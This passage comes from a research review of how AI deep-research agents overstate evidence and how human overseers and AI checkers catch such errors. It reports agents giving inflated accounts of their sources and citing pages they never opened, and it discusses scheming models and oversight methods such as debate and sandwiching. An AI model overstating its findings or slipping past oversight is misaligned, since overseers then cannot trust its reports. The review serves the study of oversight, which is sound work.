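| System | Claims scored 3 or more | Claims scored 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened (ResearcherBench) |
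|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0.5% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | unknown |

Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions enough to need rewording, and Gemini overstated nearly all of its own. One Gemini report, on protecting self-driving cars from fake GPS signals, claimed that a car combining GPS with other sensors could not be fooled even by a perfect imitation of a satellite. The evidence it cited showed that combining sensors makes cars harder to fool but sometimes fails.

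Some questions seem to make smoothing more likely. A question such as "which approach appears more promising and why?" presupposes that one approach is better, and an agent may drop qualifications to justify its choice. Requests for an overview can also lead an agent to generalise from one finding to the whole field. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but a given system did not smooth noticeably more in the reports where it cited more, so asking an agent to cite fewer sources would probably not help.

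### How far to trust the score

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the claims themselves, without knowing which system had written them. Their scores were identical 58% of the time and within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5's scores matched one researcher's almost as often, with 56% identical and 93% within one point. But that researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, so the exact percentages in the table depend considerably on the judge.

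Other judges were much harsher. On the same 73 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna an average of 2.88, compared with 1.71 from GPT-5 and 1.96 from the annotator. GPT-5 was more lenient than the annotator towards Luna, another OpenAI model, and stricter towards DR Tulu and Gemini. This could be chance with so few claims, but it is a reason to be cautious about the size of the gaps between companies. The ranking is more reliable, because all the judges and the annotator placed Luna best, DR Tulu next and Gemini worst.

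The evidence gathered by the two search agents also helped in a separate test, in which Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their ResearcherBench reports and scored the results against expert-written criteria. Revising without new material raised the scores by about one point or less out of 100. Revising with the gathered evidence raised them by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. These gains were at least as large as those from using the full documents, which were five to ten times as long.

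The judge measures smoothing only against the cited documents. Its instructions describe the supplied evidence as "the entire universe", so a report that omits every unfavourable study can get a perfect score. The judge also has no reason to penalise excessive caution, since a claim like "chatbot feedback might help some pupils" needs no repair however strong the evidence is.

### Reading the documents

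One likely cause of smoothing is that agents cite pages they haven't opened. In 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. The figures for the Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so the researchers couldn't see how much text the models received from search alone. QUEST opened most of the pages it cited and still smoothed heavily, but a smaller model read the pages for it and passed on extracts chosen to fit what QUEST was looking for.

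An agent that relies on abstracts may also repeat their overstatements. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six journals, the claim was weaker in the discussion section than anywhere else in the paper, including the abstract. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. All eight journals came from one publisher and Thelwall used one model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

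Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether access to the documents would help by giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of everything their original reports had cited, turning off web search, and having them write the reports again. They also tried adding instructions to state each result's setting, not generalise beyond it, point out disagreements, not combine findings into a stronger conclusion, and say when the sources did not support one. The table shows the share of claims that scored 3 or more.

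| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the overstated claims. Instructions alone did little for Luna, probably because an agent can't mention a limitation it has never read. The instructions closely resemble the scoring rubric, so some of the gain may come from writing in the style that the judge rewards. But the agents had not simply stopped drawing conclusions, since the new reports were longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer main conclusions.

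The official can copy this fairly easily. Once she has the sources for the decisive claims, she can give the agent their full text and the same instructions, and ask for a new conclusion. That conclusion would still leave out the two trials, because she would give the agent only documents it had already chosen.

### Summaries of single papers

Smoothing also occurs when a model has only one source. Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarise 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, producing 4,900 summaries. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

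By this definition, 20% of the original medical abstracts had generalised conclusions. For summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3, the figure was 26 to 73 percentage points higher, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by several models as in medical experts' summaries of the same articles. If 20% of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, this odds ratio would mean about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the experts' rate.

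Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues had better results with instructions, possibly because theirs named the specific mistakes to avoid. They also tested newer models on a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The study measured wording, and broader wording isn't always an error. One summary counted as a generalisation because it said coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract said "did not". Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The models they tested are also old by now. But Claude did well in this study, while newer Claude models had much higher rates of smoothing in the other, which suggests that a model can summarise single papers carefully and still overstate what many papers show together.

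### How readers interpret broad claims

Claims such as "chatbot feedback raises exam scores" are called generics. They don't specify whether they apply to all, most or some pupils. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how broadly different groups of readers interpret them. In the study, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated research conclusions on five-point scales. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the same conclusions in 50 trials each.

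Across all groups, generics seemed to apply to more people than the other versions did. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. A researcher might therefore write a generic intending a narrow meaning, and a model might restate it more broadly. The official would probably also read it more broadly than the researcher intended.

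The participants also chose the wording they thought best for a hypothetical finding about a treatment. Of the humans, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that this wording was clear and confident, while DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans. Cautious wording need not make a claim much less credible. Readers rated past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, and hedged claims slightly less. However, the ratings don't fully separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the reader believes the result applies.

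### Safety assessments built from many papers

The UK AI Security Institute has argued that faulty aggregation could be dangerous in research on AI itself. Some developers hope AI agents will do much of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of agents helps establish that the next is safe. This produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective.

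They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Individual papers might contain errors that nobody notices. Or every paper might be correct, including its stated uncertainty, but the people or agents who combine them might ignore what the papers have in common. Their example is ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

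Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the probability of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the probability to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability remains 20%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 50, roughly 80 times as high.

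Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to find in AI research:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
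- Agents can produce far more papers, which creates more possible connections between them and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- Agents may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. The official could try the chatbot in a few schools and measure the results before buying it for the rest. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research can't rely on this check, because a dangerous AI system, once deployed, could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

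Their argument also applies to dividing a difficult judgment into easier ones. Existing methods of scalable oversight mostly assume that the answers are easy to recombine. In debate, for instance, the parts form a deductive argument. But if the answers are probabilities with shared sources of error, a person could judge every part correctly and still reach the wrong overall judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping the dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. They also consider selecting a few key papers, but this means trusting whoever selects them.

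One objection is that people already discount evidence from sources they don't fully trust. A LessWrong commenter, replying to a summary of the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expects researchers to know that AI-generated work contains errors and to change their minds less because of it. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

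This answers part of the argument, but the discount has to apply to the whole body of work, because discounting each paper separately doesn't account for an assumption they all share. If a cautious reader in the example above divides the odds by 1.5 for each paper instead of 2, ten papers still reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.4%, well below the correct 2%.

Another reader, who works on testing physical AI systems such as robots, argued that some of the work is easier to supervise than the paper implies, because testers can measure whether they have covered the relevant situations and whether the system behaved acceptably in them. The reader conceded that this doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about experimental alignment research, because it resembles normal science, which people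 have a good record of evaluating. He still thinks some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

Supporters of the Institute's argument can cite a LessWrong reader's comparison of the problem to the models that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. The modellers estimated the correlations between loans using data from a period when house prices had only risen, and the bundles failed when prices fell. The comparison shows that experts can make this mistake at great cost, but not how often AI agents would make it. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on sets of correlated events, which would provide some direct evidence.

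### The claim about all pupils

The official can test the last sentence of the homework review by writing down the premise it needs. The review reports a gain of 0.4 standard deviations in secondary schools and 0.3 among university students. To extend these results to all pupils, she has to add the premise that feedback which helps teenagers and adults also helps eight-year-olds. Nothing in the review supports this premise. The sentence would probably score 3 on the smoothing scale, because its direction holds but its scope has to change.

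The score would be worse if she compared the same sentence with the source documents, as Singha Roy and colleagues do. With the 0.4 corrected, only the university trial would show a substantial gain against a comparison group, so the evidence would be mixed and the sentence would score about 4. If she also added the two missing trials, the evidence from schools would show almost no effect, and the sentence would need to be replaced, for a score of 5.

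Only the 3 measures the inference alone, because the other two scores also reflect a misquoted number and a biased selection. If the official saw only a 5, she might attribute all of it to the agent's reasoning and ask for more cautious wording. She should therefore first compare the conclusion with the review's own account of its sources, then correct that account and compare again.

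## How well human overseers catch errors

So far, the official has always known which fault to look for, but a real overseer has to notice that something is wrong without a hint. Researchers can measure how often people do this only on tasks where somebody else knows the right answer.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design, now known as sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts lack some of the knowledge the task requires. They use the model to do the task as reliably as they can without expert help, and the experts then score the result. Everyone may be in the non-experts' position with future AI systems, but in the experiment the experts can tell them when the model has misled them. Cotra's example was people with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a language model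 that had learned from both good research and nonsense.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using questions with known answers in place of expert judges. Participants chatted with a language model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

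| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. But each average for people comes from only four participants, because Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth participant from each group who had scored above 80% unaided and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers seldom do.

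Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and doubted that the participants had judged the model's arguments. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. They found no such pattern for the story questions.

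Participants could have improved their scores by copying the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own. Each exam question had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. The model also scored 57% when asked the questions directly, with no worked reasoning. If that person copies the model's answers instead of guessing, she will get about 76%, almost exactly what participants scored with its help. The match may be a coincidence, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions she didn't know. People may also simply talk longer about hard questions. But if this is how the participants succeeded, their advantage over the model would disappear once it knew everything they did.

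### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI model had picked the right one for three quarters of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

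In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 without looking anything up. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally got the question wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

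In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer with its step-by-step reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question, without AI tools. Half of them also received six questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Ten more people who never saw GPT-4's answer also scored 73%, so reading it gave no clear benefit to people who were going to search anyway.

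Searching made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so searching helped somewhat. But it still raised confidence in wrong answers in a later wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer.

GPT-4's answers cited no sources for participants to check, but participants could search for the answer to the question or look up claims in GPT-4's explanation. The first wave's instructions told anyone with time left over to verify the reasons GPT-4 had given. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they confirmed any claim in its explanation. This is still a guess, because their analysis doesn't separate the two kinds of search. If it is right, participants took true premises as proof that the reasoning was sound.

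Suppose an AI's answer is right three times out of four and rests on four independent factual claims. Each claim is true 95% of the time when the answer is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, because wrong answers often come from bad reasoning about true facts. Confirming one claim therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.12, and confirming all four should raise a reader's confidence from 75% to 82%. If she doubles the odds with each confirmation instead, she will end up 98% confident. The official could make the same mistake after opening dozens of links in the homework review and finding that nearly all of them match.

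The list of research questions may have failed because many of the questions were poor. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only about 40% of the questions it suggested would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version of the paper, adds that the results apply to these simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

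### Showing people evidence without a verdict

People and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. This was the average result in Vaccaro and others' review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. A team at Google DeepMind found a way to avoid this for one task, judging whether a sentence written by an AI is accurate.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users. Careful human raters had already established which sentences were accurate. The team built an AI checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times. Its rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

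The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Members of the public, working without it, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the checker's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's rating otherwise. This raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

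They then tested which parts of the checker's work to show people. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the difficult sentences with different displays. The only display that significantly improved overall accuracy showed the search results and selected quotations, but not the checker's reasoning, verdict or confidence. When the checker's verdict was right, people with this display were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 62% without help, so the evidence didn't mislead them.

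People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the checker was right, scoring 86%, or 84% if the display included its confidence. But when the checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. Showing the confidence did not prevent this, even though it was fairly accurate and the display included a warning that the verdict could be wrong. These displays therefore did not significantly improve results overall.

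| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI checker alone | 87.7% |
| Checker when confident, otherwise unaided people | 89.3% |
| Checker when confident, otherwise people shown evidence | 91.3% |

Some of the last improvement may come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Practice certainly mattered in a later round, when individuals without help scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%. By then, showing them the evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help.

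For the homework review, this suggests that an AI checker should show the official the study's table of results before giving its assessment of the 0.4. She may not need even the table once she has checked a few hundred such claims. The rule for assigning cases has a more basic limitation, because it can only be applied to sentences in the review, and the review has no sentence about the two missing trials.

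### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a judge, in the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question the AI. In most of these experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. A deep research agent resembles an open consultant because it settles on a conclusion and then argues for it.

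*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier debate results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. A 2024 study found that debate did not consistently help AI judges when there was no hidden text. The official's situation falls between the last two cases, because she could open the documents the agent read but doesn't have time to read most of them.

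Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment in 2026 with 507 people, using questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate on supersonic aircraft, the two sides disagreed about whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

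Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant change. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This evidence for debate is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made people doubt their answers would have raised their score. The 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%.

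Accuracy also rose in the study's other debate groups, though not always significantly. It reached 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges had more mixed results than the paper's title suggests. Without true or false beliefs planted in their instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training, so debate had little room to help. With planted beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly and other models did not.

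Jain and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate, in which people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided the harm done by a single wrong verdict, but it didn't raise accuracy. The debate had twice as much text as any other display, so people may have ignored much of it.

For the official, the main advantage of debate is that someone has to look for opposing evidence. An agent assigned to argue that the chatbot doesn't work would have a reason to search for trials that found no effect, though it might be blocked by the same paywall.

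### Reducing a disagreement to one point

Following a whole debate may be no easier for a judge than following a whole review. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a method that tries to narrow the problem before a judge sees it. Two AI models that have given different answers work in rounds. In each round, both look for the crux, the specific premise, reasoning step or smaller question on which they disagree, and then each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a judge reads the exchange.

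For the homework review, the crux might be whether the secondary-school study found a gain of 0.4 or 0.04, which the official could settle by checking the source's table of results. If both agents accepted the same numbers, the crux might be whether results from university students apply to eight-year-olds, and she would have to judge an inference. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to showing an overseer which kind of judgment to make. But if both agents had missed the same trials, no disagreement would reveal the omission.

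Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. With it, judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debate and 57.0% after reading a separate case from each model, but always trusting the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues did not test the method on people; all the judges were AI models. The two models reached agreement on 607 questions, and the main judge accepted the agreed answer on 605 of them, although its scores imply that more than a third of those answers were wrong. Nobody knows yet whether a person would check the crux more carefully or be just as reassured by the models' agreement.

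### Short answers and long reviews

None of these experiments used a literature review. For each experiment, the table lists the material the judges had and which of the four faults the task most resembled.

| Experiment | What the judge assessed | Time or length | Closest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exams | A choice of four answers | No fixed limit | None in particular |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | A choice of four answers | 5 minutes | Citation faithfulness, when participants asked for quotations and looked them up |
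| Recchia and colleagues, chat | A choice of two answers | About 7 minutes | Inference, when participants noticed contradictions |
| Recchia and colleagues, web search | An answer with reasons | About 20 minutes | Inference, mixed with factual errors |
| Jain and colleagues | One sentence | About 4 minutes | Citation faithfulness, and source quality when web pages were unreliable |
| Carro and colleagues | A choice of two statements | Up to 600 words | Selection, in that judges heard the opposing case |
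| Jiang and colleagues (AI judges) | A multiple-choice answer | Up to 5 rounds | Inference or factual errors, depending on the crux |

Nobody removed relevant studies from a text to see whether readers would notice. Source quality also got little attention, although Jain's participants had to decide which web pages to believe.

Someone who answers a multiple-choice question with options A and B also knows that one of them is right and what the alternative to the AI's answer is. The homework review gives the official only one conclusion, so she has to think of the alternatives herself. The right answer may also be that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which was not an option in most of these experiments.

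A long review has more room than a short answer to make a good impression. The review that Claude wrote from its own selection of papers seemed competent to Lahlou and colleagues at first, but on closer reading they found that it did not distinguish well between strong and weak studies. They had collected the papers themselves, so a reader new to the subject would probably have found this weakness harder to notice.

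Dividing a long review into short judgments reintroduces the problem of combining them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also point out that each extra check gives a sound claim another chance to fail. Suppose the official wrongly rejects a good citation 2% of the time. If all ten citations in a review are good, she has an 82% chance of passing them all. With 200 good citations, the chance is under 2%. A rule that rejects a review after one failed check would therefore reject almost every long review, whatever its quality.

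### An experiment on separate ratings

A limited search turned up no experiment in which people rated the sources and the inferences of AI-written reviews separately. The closest evidence is from military intelligence, where officers usually gave a source and its information matching grades. An experiment on AI-written reviews would be fairly easy to design.

The researchers would begin with AI-written reviews that subject experts had checked and corrected. From each review they would make four versions, each with a single fault that makes the conclusion wrong. They could give a weak study too much weight, remove the trials that found no effect, change 0.04 to 0.4, or extend a conclusion about university students to all pupils. Participants would be people like the official, who read reports for a living but don't know the subject. As in sandwiching, only the experts would know what was wrong.

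Planted faults can be easier to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation*, a 2026 benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, used a language model to insert contradictions into papers, and human raters found poor links between neighbouring sentences in 34% of a sample of 50. Researchers who plant errors should therefore rewrite the surrounding passage and include some errors that AI agents made on their own. Removing a study leaves fewer traces than inserting text. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions.

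The experiment needs three groups with the same reviews, the same access to sources and the same total time, including the time spent on forms:

- The first group gives one rating of how far the conclusion deserves trust.
- The second rates sources, selection, citations and inference separately, then gives the same overall rating.
- The third reads a description of the four faults but gives only the overall rating.

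Without the third group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the separate ratings had helped or whether people had simply benefited from knowing what to look for.

Every group should also read sound reviews, because a participant who distrusts everything will catch every fault. Participants should rate faulty reviews lower overall than sound ones and be able to say what needs repair. The researchers could also check whether a misquoted number lowers the second group's rating for citations but not for inference. If all four ratings fall together, they are not really separate.

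Suppose people who give a single rating catch 40% of the faults and people who give separate ratings catch 55%. Each group would need about 170 readings of reviews with a given type of fault to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference for that type. A study with three groups, each reading sound reviews and reviews with four types of fault, would need about 170 readings per group of each of the five kinds. That comes to about 2,600 readings, or nearly 2,000 hours at 45 minutes each. The number would be higher if each person read several reviews, because one person's judgments tend to be alike. This is expensive but not unusual, since the participants in Recchia's second experiment spent about 1,700 hours searching the web.

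Separate ratings would probably help most with the overstretched conclusion, because the form would make people compare that conclusion with the findings. They would probably help least with the missing trials, since a participant who doesn't know that trials are missing can rate the selection as good. If the second group did no better than the third, the ministry could drop the form and give its officials the list of faults.

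## How well AI checkers catch each kind of error

The official could ask another AI model to check the review instead of reading 200 sources herself. Most studies of deep research agents already use AI checkers, which are models that verify or grade another model's text. These checkers are much better at finding some faults than others.

### Unsupported citations

The rates of unsupported citations that Goo and colleagues measured in the same answers varied widely, mainly because some checkers are far stricter than others. The researchers tried them on 208 scientific claims from a dataset called SciFact, in which people had labelled whether a passage supports each claim. Three of the five checkers show the range:

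| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, which tests whether one text implies another | 25% | 97% |

The strictest checker rejected three-quarters of the good claims, so much of the highest rate, about 18%, probably consists of false alarms.

The checkers also disagree about which citations are bad. The published agreement figures imply that, in a sample of 300 citations, AttrScore flagged 13 and GPT-4o flagged 20, but only 5 were on both lists. If the official switched checkers, she would get a mostly different list of citations to read. A majority vote would not help much, because without human labels she still couldn't tell which checkers were right.

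### Setting a threshold from human labels

Goo and colleagues therefore keep an imperfect checker and use human labels to decide when it should flag a citation. The technique, called conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. People label a set of citations and set aside the unsupported ones.
2. The checker gives each of these a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim.
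3. Someone chooses what share of unsupported citations to catch, such as 90%.
4. The n scores go in order from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 scores, this is the 90th.
5. The checker flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold, and a person reads those.

If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so the checker has a 90% chance of flagging it. This holds even if the checker is poor, but a poor checker also gives many good citations low scores, so people have to read more of them.

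Goo and colleagues used QASA, a set of questions about research papers, to set a threshold for a 90% catch rate. That threshold flagged an average of 2.5% to 6.1% of citations, depending on how the AI system produced its answers. At those rates, the official would have to read 5 to 12 of the 200 citations in the homework review.

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, and these may not. The unsupported examples from QASA were easy because they paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper, whereas a misquoted source is usually on the right topic. When the researchers applied the same threshold to the 71 unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages contradict the claims, it caught only 37%. A threshold that caught 90% of them would flag about 46% of citations, or 92 of the official's 200.

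SciFact is close to a worst case, so a real review probably falls in between. The 0.4 in the homework review is probably one of the hard cases, because the study's table differs from the claim only by a decimal point.

Setting a better threshold requires labelled citations from the system people will use, including citations the checker passed. In a test with only 25 unsupported examples, the method still caught 92% on average, against a target of 90%. But if 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, someone has to read about 500 to find 25. That is too much work for one review, though it might be worthwhile for a ministry that uses the same agent every week.

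Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEER* that most citation checkers also skip sentences without citations. Their checker looks for the earlier sentences that an uncited sentence depends on, then tests the uncited sentence against the sources cited there. In the homework review, the checker could trace the final claim about all pupils back to the study of university students.

### Errors in whole reports

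Many benchmarks have an AI judge read a whole report and give it a score. *Time to REFLECT* tests such judges with 472 pairs. Each pair contains an agent's report, or a record of its work, and a copy with one planted fault. The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if the sound one gets the higher score. The best judges succeeded on 47.5% of the pairs of reports, 45.7% of the pairs with a fault in the agent's reasoning, and 54.5% of the pairs with a fault in how it used its tools.

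These results are not quite as bad as they look, because ties count as failures. A judge that gives both versions 8 out of 10 has missed the fault but has not preferred the faulty version. Judges did better when they scored a report one passage at a time, with GPT-5.4's success rate rising from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. But some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to see in the whole report.

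Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, tests individual claims against the wider literature. It searches for relevant papers, summarises them, and then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. To measure its accuracy, they needed to know which claims were true, but expert labels proved unreliable. PhD-level specialists checked claims in their own fields, among which the researchers had hidden 143 with known answers. The specialists got 60.8% of the 143 right. Since 120 of these contained a planted error, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. At least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes must have been false claims that they accepted.

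Huang and colleagues responded by letting AI checkers challenge the labels. When a checker disagrees with a label, it has to submit its evidence, and an expert decides whether that evidence is stronger than the reasons for the existing label. The researchers score the checker only after making any corrections to the labels. The table shows what happened to the 143 hidden claims in the first round of challenges.

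| | AI checker right | AI checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right at first | 64 claims, all still right afterwards | 23 claims, 4 changed to wrong |
| Expert wrong at first | 40 claims, 32 corrected | 16 claims, none corrected |

This raised the experts' accuracy to 80%, and two more rounds with stronger checkers raised it to 90.9%. The experts usually resisted bad advice, unlike the non-experts in Recchia's experiments, who grew more confident in wrong answers as they searched.

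Against the revised labels, DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of claims correctly when it ran on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% when it ran on GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version caught roughly three-quarters of the unsupported claims. Four older fact-checkers scored between 53% and 59%, no better than accepting every claim. But DeepFact-Eval's own challenges had led to some of the label changes, so the labels may favour it. Huang and colleagues recognise this risk and plan a new expert audit whenever revisions affect more than 5% of the labels.

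At the reported $1.16 per claim, checking the homework review would cost about $230. Checking ten related claims at a time would reduce this to about $42, with 76% accuracy.

### Flawed study designs

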